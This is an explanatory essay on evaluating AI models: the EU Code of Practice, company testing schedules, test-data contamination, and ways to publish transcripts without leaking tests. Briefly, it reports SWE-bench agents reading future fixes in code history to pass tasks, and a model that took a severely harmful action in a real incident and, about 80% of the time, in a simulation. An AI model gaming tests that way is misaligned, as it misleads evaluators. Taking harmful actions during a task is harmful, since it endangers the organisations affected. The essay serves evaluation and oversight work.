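The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats evaluation as continuing throughout a model's life, so one test before release is not enough. Under the Code, evaluations should also be valid and reproducible. Its glossary mentions keeping test data out of training, for example by respecting canary strings, as possible evidence that a result is valid, but this does not require companies to record which test items a model has seen.

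According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, companies that sign the code must have independent evaluators test their models unless they can't find a qualified evaluator or the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The case for similarity is based partly on benchmark scores, so if earlier exposure to the test raised or lowered those scores, it could affect whether outsiders test the model at all.

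Company frameworks have dealt with repetition mainly by setting a schedule for new tests, which doesn't establish whether the old test items are still usable. The first versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published in 2023 and 2024, tied new testing to increases in effective training compute of two, four and six times respectively.

McCaslin and colleagues quote 2025 commitments in which OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its tests, its capability evaluations and the reasons for its deployment decisions, and Anthropic promised to release key information without sensitive details. Neither commitment, as quoted, mentions reporting whether a model had already seen the test. Both companies have sometimes reported this, as Anthropic did for AIME and OpenAI for ExploitBench.

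These rules also change often. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July, according to the version history cited by Angulo and colleagues. A test record should therefore include the version of the policy in force at the time.

### Publishing transcripts without giving away the test

Public transcripts let outsiders find mistakes that the evaluator missed. After users discovered that agents could read future fixes in SWE-bench's code history, they checked the published transcripts to see how much this had affected the leaderboard. But a transcript usually contains the question and often the answer, so a later model may train on both. Transcripts of dangerous-capability tests can also show people how to carry out an attack.

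CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private. This works better if the evaluator first publishes hashes of all the transcripts and then lets an outsider choose the sample at random, which prevents the evaluator from leaving out or editing transcripts that show faults. A small sample is suitable for finding common faults but not rare ones. If 5% of runs were faulty, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At the 0.3% rate that CAISI found on Cybench, the same chance would require about 1,000 transcripts.

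Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript with light redactions and withheld others to protect the organisations involved. It also built a simulated version of the incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Future models may train on the published transcript and recognise the simulation, which would make it harder for Anthropic to tell whether an even lower rate reflects a general improvement in behaviour.

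Outside reviewers can examine material that is unsafe to publish. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4, METR (2025) confirmed that the company's redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked, but criticised one of the report's claims as imprecise. McCaslin and colleagues recommend similar statements from third parties when a company has to omit hazardous details.

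Readers then have to trust the reviewer, and some want to see more of the evidence. A letter from US Representative Casar's office asks Anthropic to commit to publishing a full timeline, its resampling results and all of METR's findings.

Reviewers must also protect what they receive. METR (2026) sorts its data into four levels: published material, unpublished results from public models, results from private models or with hidden reasoning, and business secrets such as training methods. Evaluators should also consider whether the test needs to stay secret, since a transcript from a public model can contain the answer key.

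An evaluator could publish the configuration, the exposure log and the hashes while the test is still in use. Once the test is retired, the evaluator could add any transcripts that are safe to publish, with a canary string in every file.
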